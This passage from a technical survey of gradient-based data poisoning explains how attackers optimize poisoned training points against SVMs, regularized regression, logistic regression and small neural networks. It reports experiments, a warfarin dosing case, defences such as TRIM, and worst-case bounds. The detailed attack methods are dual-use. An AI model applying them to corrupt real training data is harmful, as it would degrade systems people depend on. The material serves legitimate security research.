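A one-dimensional example shows why the three sets have to stay unchanged. Suppose the clean data are a positive example at 1 and a negative example at $-1$, with $C = 10$, so the boundary lies at 0. The attacker adds a point labelled negative at $x_c$. While $x_c$ is below $-1$, the added point is a reserve point and the boundary doesn't move. When $x_c$ is between $-1$ and about 0.55, the added point replaces the clean negative example on the margin, and the boundary lies midway between $x_c$ and 1, at $(1 + x_c)/2$.

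The response is therefore 0 to the left of $-1$ and 1/2 to the right. With the point at $-0.9$, the boundary is at 0.05. The formula predicts that moving the point left by 0.5 will move the boundary left by 0.25. The boundary moves only 0.05, because the point stops having any effect once it crosses $-1$.

An attacker could avoid such errors by computing the largest step that leaves the sets intact, but Biggio and colleagues found this difficult to do along an arbitrary direction. They also rejected the usual line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps a good one, because re-solving the SVM after a large step can take a great deal of computation. Instead they normalized the gradient to length 1 and took many small steps of fixed size, updating the SVM after each step with an incremental algorithm that starts from the existing solution.

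The factor $\alpha_c$ in the gradient causes a different failure. If the poisoning point becomes a reserve point, $\alpha_c$ is zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops. In the example, a point at $-1.5$ has zero gradient, although moving it past $-1$ would shift the boundary. Starting the point well away from the region where it would be in reserve avoids this. The copied example with a flipped label usually meets this condition, because it starts on the wrong side of the boundary.

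With a linear kernel, the attack point can also move outwards indefinitely. Its weight $\alpha_c$ cannot exceed $C$, but its contribution to the weight vector, $\alpha_c y_c x_c$, grows with the size of $x_c$. Biggio and colleagues therefore confined the point to a box. On artificial two-dimensional data, the attack on the linear kernel ended in a corner of the box, while the attack on the Gaussian kernel stopped at a maximum in the interior.

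### One bad digit in a hundred

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to train a linear SVM with $C = 1$ on three two-digit tasks: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. The training set had 100 images. The attacker controlled a single poisoning point and measured success on 500 validation images. In the runs shown, gradient ascent raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The initial error already includes the effect of adding a copied image with a flipped label, so the increase comes from optimizing that image's pixels. The optimization also changed the image in recognizable ways. For example, the lower part of the 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

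These effects are large for one image, but they come from individual runs with far fewer training examples than each image has pixels. Biggio and colleagues also tried adding more poisoning points, averaging the results over random samples of the same size. Error grew steadily with the share of poison but varied a lot between samples, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. The experiment shows that following the gradient produces much more effective poison than flipping a label at random, but it is weak evidence about how much damage one point would do to a classifier trained on thousands of images.

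The attacker also had to control the label, which is realistic if the attacker supplies labelled data, but not if a trusted person labels the examples afterwards. Digits are convenient because the pixels are the features, so the optimized vector is an image. For an email, the attacker would still have to write a message that produced the desired feature values, which Biggio and colleagues left as an open problem.

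### Coefficients that stick at zero

*Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) extended the method to three forms of linear regression. Each minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\,\Omega(w)$. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the coefficients, while the LASSO penalizes their absolute values, which selects features by setting many coefficients exactly to zero. The elastic net combines the LASSO penalty, with weight $\rho$, and the ridge penalty, with weight $1-\rho$.

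For ridge regression, the implicit formula applies directly. With $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the response solves

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma + \lambda I & \mu \\ \mu^\top & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \partial w/\partial x_c \\ \partial b/\partial x_c \end{pmatrix} = -\frac1n \begin{pmatrix} x_c w^\top + (f(x_c) - y_c) I \\ w^\top \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\mu$ is the average input and $\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$, both over the poisoned training set. For the elastic net, $\lambda I$ becomes $\lambda(1-\rho) I$, and for the LASSO it disappears.

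The absolute value has no derivative at zero, where any slope between $-1$ and $1$ is admissible. This seems to allow many possible gradients, but Xiao and colleagues did not have to search through them, since the optimality condition determines the slope by requiring the penalty's gradient to cancel the gradient of the data loss with respect to that coefficient. They then assumed that the optimality conditions continue to hold as the poisoning point moves.

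That assumption needs care for coefficients at zero. Such a coefficient normally stays at zero when the data change slightly, and the slope adjusts instead. The correct response therefore comes from the rows and columns of the active set, the features with nonzero coefficients. The published system includes every feature and holds all the slopes fixed, so taken literally it can assign a response to coefficients that do not move.

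The one-parameter regression from the previous section shows what happens when the active set changes. With its penalty $w^2/2$ replaced by $5|w|$ and $y_c = -1$ as before, the coefficient is $(3 - x_c)/(8 + x_c^2)$ for $x_c$ below 3. Between 3 and 13 the coefficient is zero, so the attacker's gradient is also zero, as it is for a reserve point in an SVM. Beyond 13 the coefficient becomes slightly negative, which would raise the attacker's objective a little further, but gradient ascent from $x_c = 1$ would stop at 3.

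Xiao and colleagues tested the attacks on detecting malware in PDF files. Each of the 114 features counted how often a keyword appeared in a file, with the count capped at 20. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five random draws. Adding 75 poisoned points, which made up 20% of the resulting training set, raised the LASSO's error from about 2% to about 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Adding copies of random training files with flipped labels raised the error much less.

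The effect on feature selection appeared sooner. To measure it, they compared the $k$ features with the largest coefficients before and after poisoning. If the two lists share $r$ of the $d$ features, the stability index is

$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)},$$

which is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for lists drawn independently at random. With 30 features chosen from 114, an index of zero corresponds to an overlap of about eight. Poisoning less than 5% of the data was enough to bring the LASSO close to zero. Ridge regression held up better, perhaps because it spreads weight over more features. The LASSO's reputation for robustness rests on its handling of random noise, whereas poison pushes the fit consistently in one direction.

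The attacks worked about equally well when the attacker used a separate sample of 300 files instead of the real training data. This need not hold for every dataset. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that some LASSO feature-selection problem is secure, with high probability, against an attacker who cannot see the training set, but highly vulnerable to one who can. In the paper's construction, a few poisoned examples are enough to get one "unstable" feature selected, but the attacker must see the data to know which feature it is.

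### From classifiers to chosen models and continuous labels

These derivations follow a common method, which Mei and Zhu (2015) described for a broad family of learners in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. They replaced the inner training problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero-gradient condition to problems with constraints. They then treated the trained parameters as an implicit function of the data and used its gradient to update the data. Their examples were SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression.

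They also changed the attacker's goal. In Costa and colleagues' description, the attacker chooses a target model and looks for the smallest changes to the training set that will make the learner produce it. The logistic regression test used a single dataset of spam emails and artificial target coefficients. Training on the poisoned data gave coefficients close to the target, which shows that the optimization worked but is little evidence of whether a real attacker could benefit.

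In regression, the attacker can also optimize the label, or response variable. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) optimized it together with the features, which adds only one column to the mixed derivative. In the original one-parameter regression with the squared penalty, where $x_c = 1$ and $w^* = 0.7$, raising $y_c$ by a small amount raises the slope by a tenth of that amount. The attacker's gradient with respect to $y_c$ is therefore $(-0.3)(0.1) = -0.03$, so the attacker lowers $y_c$ while increasing $x_c$.

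Jagielski and colleagues tested four regression methods (ordinary least squares, ridge, LASSO and elastic net) on data from health care, loan assessment and real estate. As a baseline, they adapted the attack by Xiao and colleagues, which leaves the response variable fixed after initialization. In the strongest results they highlight, their own attack produced a mean squared error 6.83 times that of the baseline attack and 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. In a case study on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, it changed the doses of 75% of patients by an average of 93.49%.

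They also analysed the gradient for unregularized regression. It pushes a poisoning point's response value further in the direction in which the fitted line has already moved, so effective poisoning points tend to end up at extreme values. This suggested an attack that needs no gradient. It draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds their features to the corners of the permitted box, and sets each response to whichever extreme gives the larger loss. The attacker needs only rough statistics of the data and the ability to query the model. This attack was slightly less effective than optimization but much faster.

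Both kinds of attack can be countered. Jagielski and colleagues' defence, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model and keeps only the points with the smallest errors. The version they present takes the number of poisoned points as an input. They report mean squared errors within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Attacks optimized against an undefended learner may therefore do much less damage to one that discards suspicious points.

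### Is the gradient needed at all?

Rounding random points to corners works nearly as well in regression, and Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Hammer and the Nut* that a simple rule is also enough for linear classifiers. Their method finds a place where examples of one class are densely packed and adds a point there labeled as another class. With enough of these points, no straight boundary can separate the classes.

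The attacker estimates the density at a candidate $x_c$ by summing Gaussians centred on validation examples of the chosen class, then uses gradient ascent to move $x_c$ toward higher density. This gradient does not pass through training. To reduce the search further, the attacker builds the poisoning point as a weighted sum of a few existing examples and adjusts only the weights. About 15 weights were enough for digit images with 784 pixels, and 30 for colour images with 3,072 values.

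They compared the method with the bilevel attack by Biggio and colleagues on SVMs and the one by Demontis and colleagues on logistic regression. The tasks were two pairs of MNIST digits, with 400 training images each, and two pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 300 each. Poison made up as much as 20% of the training set. Averaged over five runs, the density method lowered accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more against weakly regularized models. The time to produce all the poison at the 20% level differed greatly:

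| Task | Learner | Bilevel attack | Density method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST pairs, 100 points | SVM | 123–168 s | about 11 s |
| MNIST pairs, 100 points | Logistic regression | 261–460 s | about 11 s |
| CIFAR-10 pairs, 75 points | SVM | 40–116 s | 6–7 s |
| CIFAR-10 pairs, 75 points | Logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 s | 7–9 s |

This is a strong case against using the bilevel method when attackers can label their own points and want to reduce a linear classifier's overall accuracy. The density method doesn't even require the training set. It is less clear how far the result extends, because the multi-class experiments compared the method only with random label flips, and Cinà and colleagues left non-linear classifiers for future work. The method also ignores the attacker's objective, so it offers no obvious way to cause an error on one chosen input while leaving other predictions unchanged.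 Each poisoned point sits among examples with a different label, so a defender would have a good chance of finding it by comparing its label with those of its neighbours.

The speed comparison also depends on how one solves the bilevel problem. The slow attacks repeatedly retrain the classifier as they move each point. Costa and colleagues instead used a general-purpose local solver to optimize the poison and the classifier's coefficients jointly, with the zero-gradient condition as a constraint. On seven of their eight datasets, five complete attempts took less than a second on average, and on the eighth they took between 8 and 68 seconds. Those datasets have at most 58 columns, far fewer than an image has pixels, so the times are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that some of the running time in the table comes from repeated retraining.

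The density method can match the bilevel attacks without being close to optimal. In the two-dimensional illustration by Cinà and colleagues, the densest spot is far from the point that maximizes validation loss. Gradient ascent finds only local maxima, so both methods may fall well short of the worst possible attack. Attacks that reduce accuracy by similar amounts can also differ in the loss that the bilevel attacker maximizes. On the spam dataset used by Costa and colleagues, raising the share of added poison from 5% to 20% increased the average attack loss from about 908 to 998, while the drop in test accuracy stayed near 26 percentage points.

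### Bounding the worst attack

Costa and colleagues turn the two-level problem into a single-level one to find how much damage the worst attack on logistic regression can do. When $\lambda > 0$, the trained coefficients are the only solution of $\nabla_w L = 0$, so maximizing over $x_c$ and $w$ together, subject to that equation, gives the same answer. The equation is hard for a global solver to handle because it contains the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which turns scores into probabilities, and multiplies the sigmoid's output by the unknown poison features.

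They remove the sigmoid with a property of the logistic loss. Write the loss on an example as $\phi(\theta) = \log(1 + e^{\theta})$, where $\theta$ is the model's score, with its sign reversed for positive examples. For any $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$\phi(\theta) + a\log a + (1-a)\log(1-a) - a\theta \;\ge\; 0,$$

with equality only when $a = \sigma(\theta)$. They give every example its own variable $a_i$ in place of $\sigma(\theta_i)$. Taking the inner product of the zero-gradient equation with $w$ then gives $\sum_i a_i\theta_i = -2\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The sum of all the left-hand sides above is therefore

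$$\sum_i \big[\phi(\theta_i) + a_i\log a_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-a_i)\big] + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

which is a convex function. Requiring it to be at most zero forces every term in the original sum to be exactly zero, since none can be negative, and so restores $a_i = \sigma(\theta_i)$. Replacing each poison vector $x_c$ with the product $h_c = a_c x_c$ then makes the zero-gradient equation linear. The only non-convex constraints left are products of pairs of variables, one set for each poisoning point.

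A global solver can handle such products by branch and bound. It divides the range of the variables into boxes and, within each box, replaces every product with linear inequalities that enclose it. The relaxed problem is convex, and its maximum is an upper bound on the damage from any attack in that box. The solver can discard a box if this bound is below the damage from an attack it has already found. Gradient ascent provides only a lower bound on the worst possible damage, because a worse attack than the one it finds may exist. With the upper bound, a defender also knows how much worse, at most, such an attack could be.

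In practice the bounds are still loose. Costa and colleagues ran two formulations, each with two sets of variable limits, on eight datasets and four poisoning budgets. None of the 128 runs proved an attack optimal within an hour. The direct formulation never improved on a bound that they could calculate from a formula without a solver, but the convex one always did. With added poison equal to 5% of the clean training set, their results on four of the datasets were:

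| Dataset | Loss under best attack found | Upper bound from formula | Upper bound from convex formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 45.6 | 149.0 | 73.8 |
| Stock index direction | 262.0 | 273.1 | 272.9 |
| Banknotes | 210.0 | 300.1 | 248.6 |
| Spam | 913.0 | 1,004.4 | 967.4 |

On spam, the best possible attack can exceed the one found by at most about 6%, so local optimization came close to the worst case. On breast cancer, the gap could be as large as 62%. The range for the stock data is also narrow, but this is because the unpoisoned classifier was right only 51.2% of the time, and a model that gave every case a probability of one half would already have a loss of about 260.

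These upper bounds apply to the loss on clean training data and to attacks with a fixed pattern of labels, half positive and half negative. An attacker who could choose the labels might do more damage. The solver also required slight restrictions on the variables $a_i$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so the numerical bounds strictly hold only for this restricted problem. Exact methods have had similar difficulty with ridge regression. Costa and colleagues cite a 2025 attack by Guedes-Ayala and colleagues that allows categorical features, which have no ordinary gradient, and report that it could reach proven optima only on toy examples.

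## Differentiating through the steps of training, 2012 to 2017

The attacks on convex learners differentiate the minimum of the training loss, which neural networks usually don't reach. Unrolled differentiation instead takes the parameters $w_T$ that a particular run of $T$ training steps produces and differentiates them with respect to the poisoning point. For gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the run is

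$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_t; x_c), \qquad t = 0, \dots, T-1,$$

and the attacker's objective becomes $A(w_T)$ instead of $A(w^*)$. If the training loss has continuous second derivatives, each step is a differentiable function of $w_t$ and $x_c$, and so $w_T$ is a differentiable function of $x_c$. The Hessian need not be invertible. In the regression with two identical features, which has infinitely many minimizers, gradient descent from a fixed start still ends at one definite pair of coefficients, and that pair has a definite response.

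However, the derivative applies only to that run. A different starting point, step size or number of steps gives a different derivative. The number of steps also has to stay fixed. Domke (2012) explains in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling* that a run that stops when it meets a convergence threshold may not be differentiable, because a tiny change in the input can add or remove a step.

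### Carrying the response forward

Write $R_t$ for the derivative of $w_t$ with respect to $x_c$, and $H_t$ and $M_t$ for the Hessian and mixed derivative at $w_t$. If the starting point doesn't depend on the poison, $R_0 = 0$. Differentiating one training step gives

$$R_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,R_t - \eta M_t .$$

The first term carries forward the poisoning point's effect on earlier steps, and the second adds the point's effect on the current gradient. The recursion runs alongside training and doesn't require storing past parameters.

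In the one-parameter regression used earlier, with $x_c = 1$, the training gradient is $10w - 7$, the Hessian is 10 and the mixed derivative is $2w + 1$. With $w_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the two recursions are

$$w_{t+1} = 0.5\,w_t + 0.35, \qquad R_{t+1} = 0.5\,R_t - 0.05\,(2w_t + 1).$$

The parameter approaches 0.7, and the response approaches the value from the implicit formula, $-0.24$:

| Steps | Parameter | Response | Error in parameter | Error in response |
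|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | −0.050 | 50% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.525 | −0.110 | 25% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.678 | −0.211 | 3.1% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.699 | −0.238 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The errors in the last two columns are relative to the values at the minimum. If the victim stops after five steps, the exact response of the victim's model is $-0.211$, not $-0.24$.

### Carrying one vector backward

The forward recursion computes the whole response, although the attacker needs only its product with $\nabla_w A$. The backward recursion computes that product directly. It starts from $a_T = \nabla_w A(w_T)$ and a running total $s = 0$, and repeats two updates for $t = T-1, \dots, 0$:

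$$s \leftarrow s - \eta\,M_t^\top a_{t+1}, \qquad a_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,a_{t+1}.$$

The method is ordinary backpropagation, with training steps in place of network layers. The vector $a_t$ is the gradient of the final objective with respect to the parameters at step $t$. Each backward step takes one Hessian-vector product and one mixed product, regardless of the number of input coordinates. At the end of the backward pass, the attacker's gradient is $s$ plus any direct term.

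The difficulty is that $H_t$ and $M_t$ depend on $w_t$, and the recursion needs the last parameters first. The simplest solution is to store every $w_t$ during training. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, compare the options, which for one poisoning point scale as follows:

| Method | Extra time | Extra memory | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
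| Forward | $dT$ | $pd$ | Yes |
| Backward, storing every step | $T$ | $pT$ | Yes |
| Backward, storing some steps and recomputing the rest | about $2T$ | $p\sqrt{T}$ | Yes |
| Backward through the last $K$ steps | $K$ | $pK$ | No |

The forward method uses less memory than the backward method when the input has fewer coordinates than training has steps, but it takes about $d$ times as long, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. For one 784-pixel image and a network with 450,000 parameters, it stores a table of about 353 million numbers and needs 784 Hessian-vector products per step. Ten poisoning points make the table ten times larger. The backward method needs one more mixed product per step for each extra point.

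Forward differentiation suits problems with few inputs. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017) point out in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* that it also allows hyperparameter updates during training, because the derivative is available at every step. This doesn't help an attacker who has to choose the poisoned data before the victim starts training.

Domke wanted to tune the parameters of models that make predictions by minimizing an "energy" function, for example to remove noise from an image. He derived backward recursions for gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from recent gradients. In one small denoising test, 15 steps of momentum or L-BFGS gave results similar to implicit differentiation, and the L-BFGS version needed many fewer gradient evaluations. For the implicit method, he tried tolerances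 from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-8}$ on a small problem and chose $10^{-4}$, the loosest that did not produce bad search directions. On a larger task, labelling outdoor scenes, the implicit method completed only a few learning iterations within a budget of several days of computing.

### Differentiating only the last steps

Truncation means stopping the backward recursion after $K$ steps, which leaves out the poison's effect on earlier training. In the regression with five steps and the objective $A = (w-1)^2/2$, the full gradient is $(-0.321875)(-0.210625)$, or about 0.0678. The backward recursion builds it up as follows:

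| Steps included | Contribution of the added step | Total so far | Share of the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.0372 | 0.0372 | 55% |
| Last 2 | 0.0179 | 0.0551 | 81% |
| Last 3 | 0.0082 | 0.0634 | 93% |
| Last 4 | 0.0034 | 0.0668 | 99% |
| All 5 | 0.0010 | 0.0678 | 100% |

Early steps contribute little because every later step halves their effect. Shaban and colleagues prove a general version for losses whose curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction, with a step size of at most one over the largest curvature. The error from keeping $K$ steps is then at most

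$$\frac{(1-\eta\mu)^K}{\eta\mu}\, C ,$$

where $C$ is the size of $\nabla_w A$ times the largest value of $\eta M_t$ over the steps left out. The error therefore falls exponentially with $K$. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) gives a bound of the same form and describes the extreme case $K = 1$, which requires no Hessian products at all.

The guarantee is much weaker for a loss that is convex only near the end of training. Negative curvature makes $I - \eta H_t$ stretch vectors instead of shrinking them, by as much as a factor of 2 per step under the same limit on step size. The bound of Shaban and colleagues then contains the factor $2^{T-K+1}$, which exceeds $10^{300}$ if truncation skips a thousand steps. The true error may be small for a neural network, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

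Shaban and colleagues also prove that optimization with even one backward step can converge to an exact stationary point, though some of the conditions rarely hold in poisoning. One condition is that the matrix $\eta M_t^\top$ has full column rank, which requires at least as many adjustable inputs as model parameters. A single digit image has far fewer pixels than even the ten-class logistic regression has parameters. They suspect that this condition can be relaxed for $K > 1$, but do not prove it. Another condition limits how strongly the direct term may interfere with the term that passes through training. An attack with no direct term satisfies this condition, but one with a penalty for conspicuous changes may not. They construct a problem that violates the condition, and in which truncation never reaches a stationary point.

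Truncation also has a close connection to the implicit formula. For suitable step sizes, the inverse of a positive definite Hessian is the sum of a series:

$$H^{-1} = \eta \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (I - \eta H)^k .$$

Once training has converged, $H_t$ and $M_t$ no longer change, so $K$ backward steps give the implicit formula with only the first $K$ terms of this series. The conjugate gradient method computes the same product in fewer steps. At a condition number of 100, reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 690 backward steps but at most 38 conjugate gradient steps, by the bound given earlier. Shaban and colleagues therefore prefer the implicit method when the exact minimum is available. When it isn't, they argue for truncation because it differentiates the steps that training actually took. In their experiments on hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, a few backward steps often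 worked about as well as the full recursion, with half the computing time and far less memory.

### When the derivative lags behind the parameters

In the regression example, the response converges more slowly than the parameter. After $t$ steps, the parameter's error is $0.7 \times 0.5^t$, while the response's error is $(0.24 + 0.14t) \times 0.5^t$. Both errors eventually shrink by about half per step, but the response's error has an extra factor that grows with $t$.

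Scieur, Gidel and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, found this pattern for quadratic losses in general. With large step sizes, the growing factor can dominate at first, so the derivative gets worse even as the parameters improve. They call this period the burn-in phase. Its length is roughly proportional to the condition number when the step size is the one that minimizes the loss fastest in the worst case. A smaller step shortens or removes the phase but slows convergence later. They confirmed the pattern with ridge regression on a breast cancer dataset.

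If the step size in the regression is raised from 0.05 to 0.18, the parameter's distance from the minimum still falls by a fifth at every step, but the error in the response grows from 0.24 to about 0.44 after five steps. The computed response is then $+0.197$, which has the wrong sign. An attacker who stopped there and used the result against a fully trained model would move the poisoning point in the wrong direction.

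Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extend the analysis beyond quadratics to training steps that always bring two parameter vectors closer together. They trace the problem to the early steps, where the recursion uses derivatives at parameters still far from the minimum. The resulting errors stay in the response until later steps shrink them. Leaving early steps out of the derivative therefore reduces both the error and the memory needed. If the regression with $\eta = 0.18$ runs to convergence and the attacker differentiates only the last five steps, the response is about $-0.319$, which has the correct sign and an error of 0.08 instead of 0.44.

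After each small move of the poisoning point, an attacker can get a similar effect by starting the new training run from the previous solution, because the early parameters are then already near the minimum. For a network, though, the resulting gradient is for continued training from that solution, whereas the victim may start from random parameters and reach a different one.

### Running training backwards

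Truncation saves memory by giving up part of the gradient. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) proposed keeping the whole gradient and running training in reverse during the backward pass to recover the parameters, instead of storing them at every step. If the parameters take up one gigabyte and training updates them tens of thousands of times, storing them all would take tens of terabytes.

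Some later papers, including the poisoning paper by Muñoz-González and colleagues, credit Domke with this idea too. But Maclaurin and colleagues say his approach kept every parameter vector in memory. That was manageable because he used few steps, and he suggested recomputing some states if storage became a problem.

Reversal relies on momentum, which gives the optimizer a velocity $v$ that combines past gradients. With decay $\gamma$ and learning rate $\alpha$, one step is

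$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\nabla_w L(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha v_{t+1}.$$

Anyone who has $w_{t+1}$ and $v_{t+1}$ can undo it in order:

1. Recover the earlier position, $w_t = w_{t+1} - \alpha v_{t+1}$.
2. Compute the gradient at $w_t$.
3. Recover the earlier velocity, $v_t = \big[v_{t+1} + (1-\gamma)\nabla_w L(w_t)\big]/\gamma$.

The velocity makes this reversal possible because it gives the size and direction of the last move, so the first step back requires no gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, so reversing it also requires the same batches in reverse order.

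This procedure fails badly with ordinary computer arithmetic. Multiplying the velocity by $\gamma$ loses its least significant digits, and dividing by $\gamma$ on the way back magnifies the error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a hundred backward steps multiply an initial rounding error in the velocity by about 38,000, not counting the error's effect on the gradients. Setting $\gamma = 1$ would avoid the loss, but the optimizer would never settle. Maclaurin and colleagues compare the decay to friction, which lets a moving object come to rest but destroys the information about where it started.

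They solved the problem by storing only the lost information. They represented the velocity as whole numbers and $\gamma$ as a fraction, such as 9/10. Suppose one entry of the velocity is 57. Dividing by 10 gives 5 with a remainder of 7, and multiplying the 5 by 9 gives 45. Adding any digit from 0 to 8 to 45 still gives a quotient of 5 when the sum is divided by 9, so the remainder can be stored by adding it, which makes the new entry 52. To reverse the step, the computer divides 52 by 9, gets 5 with a remainder of 7, and rebuilds 57 as 5 × 10 + 7. A remainder of 9 doesn't fit, so a separate buffer holds the overflow.

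On average, the buffer grows by $\log_2(1/\gamma)$ bits per parameter per step. This is about 0.15 bits at $\gamma = 0.9$, roughly 200 times less than storing a new 32-bit number, and about 0.03 bits at $\gamma = 0.98$, about a thousand times less. Memory still grows with the length of training, but much more slowly.

Maclaurin and colleagues used the method mainly to tune training settings, but they noted that training data are also continuous inputs. They started with ten blank images, one for each digit label, and adjusted every pixel to improve the trained model's performance on 10,000 validation images. The learned images had visible structure and some negative pixel values. A poisoning attacker computes the same gradient but uses it to make the model's performance worse.

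They also found that gradients through training become uninformative when the learning rate is large. To limit this, they began with small learning rates and stopped when the gradient started to grow.

### Is plain gradient descent reversible?

Two poisoning papers disagree about whether training without momentum can be reversed. Muñoz-González and colleagues list gradient descent with a fixed step size among the procedures that can be traced backwards exactly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that even SGD without momentum is non-reversible, and that reversal causes numerical problems in practice.

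The mathematics partly supports both. Undoing a step of plain gradient descent means finding the $w_t$ that satisfies

$$w_t = w_{t+1} + \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_t).$$

The unknown earlier point appears on both sides of the equation because the step used the gradient at that point. If $\eta$ is smaller than one over the largest curvature in absolute value, the equation has exactly one solution, and repeatedly substituting the latest guess into the right-hand side converges to it. Under this condition, gradient descent is reversible in exact arithmetic, but each backward step needs several gradient evaluations, whereas momentum gives the earlier position directly.

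With larger steps, different starting points can lead to the same parameter. In the regression, a step size of 0.1 sends every starting point to 0.7 in one step, so no calculation could recover the start. Rounding has the same effect even for small steps. At $\eta = 0.05$, after about 55 steps the parameter is so close to 0.7 that the two are equal in double precision. So Engstrom and colleagues are right about practical computation, unless the learner also stores the lost information.

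The 2017 algorithm doesn't solve the equation. It steps back with

$$w_{t-1} \approx w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w L(w_t),$$

which uses the gradient at the later point. It also evaluates the Hessian and mixed derivative at $w_t$, where the chain rule requires them at $w_{t-1}$. Domke's recursion for gradient descent uses the earlier point throughout.

In the regression, the true parameter after four steps is 0.656, but stepping back from the fifth with this rule gives 0.667. Exact reversal doubles the distance from 0.7 at each step, whereas this rule multiplies it by only 1.5. After five backward steps, the parameter is about 0.534, although training started at 0. The attacker's gradient is 0.0727 instead of 0.0678, about 7% too large.

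The error is this small because the last steps contribute most, and their parameters are close to the minimum. If training has nearly converged, the training gradient is close to zero, so the approximate reversal barely changes the parameters. The algorithm then sums terms of the series for $H^{-1}$ at an almost fixed point, much like truncated implicit differentiation. This approximation is reasonable for logistic regression but harder to justify for a network whose training stops early, because curvature can change a lot between steps and nothing ensures that errors from the approximate path shrink.

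### The first gradients through a neural network

Muñoz-González and colleagues applied this method to two linear classifiers, logistic regression and Adaline (an early classifier trained with squared error), and to a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. They trained each on 100 examples, gave the attacker 400 validation examples, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The attacker knew the training data and the learner, and added up to 20 poisoning points, which started as copied examples with flipped labels. Computing the gradients took 80 training steps for Adaline, 100 for logistic regression and 200 for the network.

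In the spam task, each email was described by the presence or absence of 54 words. An attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the linear classifiers' error to as much as 30% and the network's to 25%. On a second task, distinguishing ransomware from harmless programs by 400 yes-or-no features of their behaviour, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models. A hidden layer therefore does not reliably protect a learner, at least when it is this small and has only 100 clean examples.

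They also tested whether poisoning points optimized against one learner harm another. Points optimized against one linear classifier did about as much damage to the other linear classifier, but less to the network. Points optimized against the network had a much smaller effect on the linear classifiers. In these tests, an attacker who didn't know the learner would have done better with a linear surrogate.

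The error of logistic regression trained on 1,000 images of the ten handwritten digits almost doubled when less than 6% of the training points were poisoned. In another test, the attacker wanted the model to read 8s as 3s. Poisoning less than 4% of the points raised the error on 8s from about 20% to about 50%, while the error on 3s rose only slightly. The gradients were computed by differentiating through 60 training steps.

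### Ten points against a convolutional network

The last experiment in the 2017 paper used a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across an image) with more than 450,000 parameters. Earlier work had poisoned deep networks only through a surrogate, a linear classifier on top of frozen features. Muñoz-González and colleagues differentiated through the updates of every layer. They used 1,000 training images of the digits 1, 5 and 6 and added ten poisoning points. They optimized the points one at a time, in two passes over all ten, and repeated the experiment on five random splits.

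The poison raised the network's error only slightly, and not significantly. In the same setting, it raised logistic regression's error from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random label flips, so an effective attack on a linear model was possible with that task and number of points. The paper cautiously concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient to a very small share of poison, and listed the lack of a thorough evaluation as its main limitation.

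This procedure failed to find ten harmful points, but such points may still have existed. It followed an approximate gradient to a nearby local solution, and both the gradient and the solution are less reliable for the network than for logistic regression. A small change in the data can lead a retrained network to a different solution, and the actual change in loss may then differ from the predicted change. Comparing the two changes after moving a single point would help to show whether the network was resilient or the gradient was poor.

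The poisoned images suggest that the optimization may not have gone far. Those made for the convolutional network looked the same as the originals, while those made for logistic regression were visibly changed. When Muñoz-González and colleagues used the images made for the network against logistic regression, they did about as much harm as random label flips. The researchers suggested that the shape of the network's decision function might explain the tiny changes, since small perturbations can also fool a network at test time. But those test-time perturbations cause errors, whereas the changes to the poisoned images had almost no effect on accuracy.

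The experiments also can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the amount of poison, because ten points were less than 1% of the training set, while the spam attacks used up to 15%. Five splits of an easy task, distinguishing three digits, also give little power to detect a small increase in error. Poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network either, which is some evidence of resilience that doesn't depend on the network's gradient, though only against poison designed for a different model.

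Later evidence suggests that neural networks are not generally immune to attacks on their training data. Engstrom and colleagues lowered a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78% by using exact gradients and modifying the training procedure to make those gradients more useful. Their attack differs from the 2017 experiment in its data, model and budget, so it doesn't explain why the ten points in that experiment failed.

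## Influence functions and their failures on neural networks, from 2017

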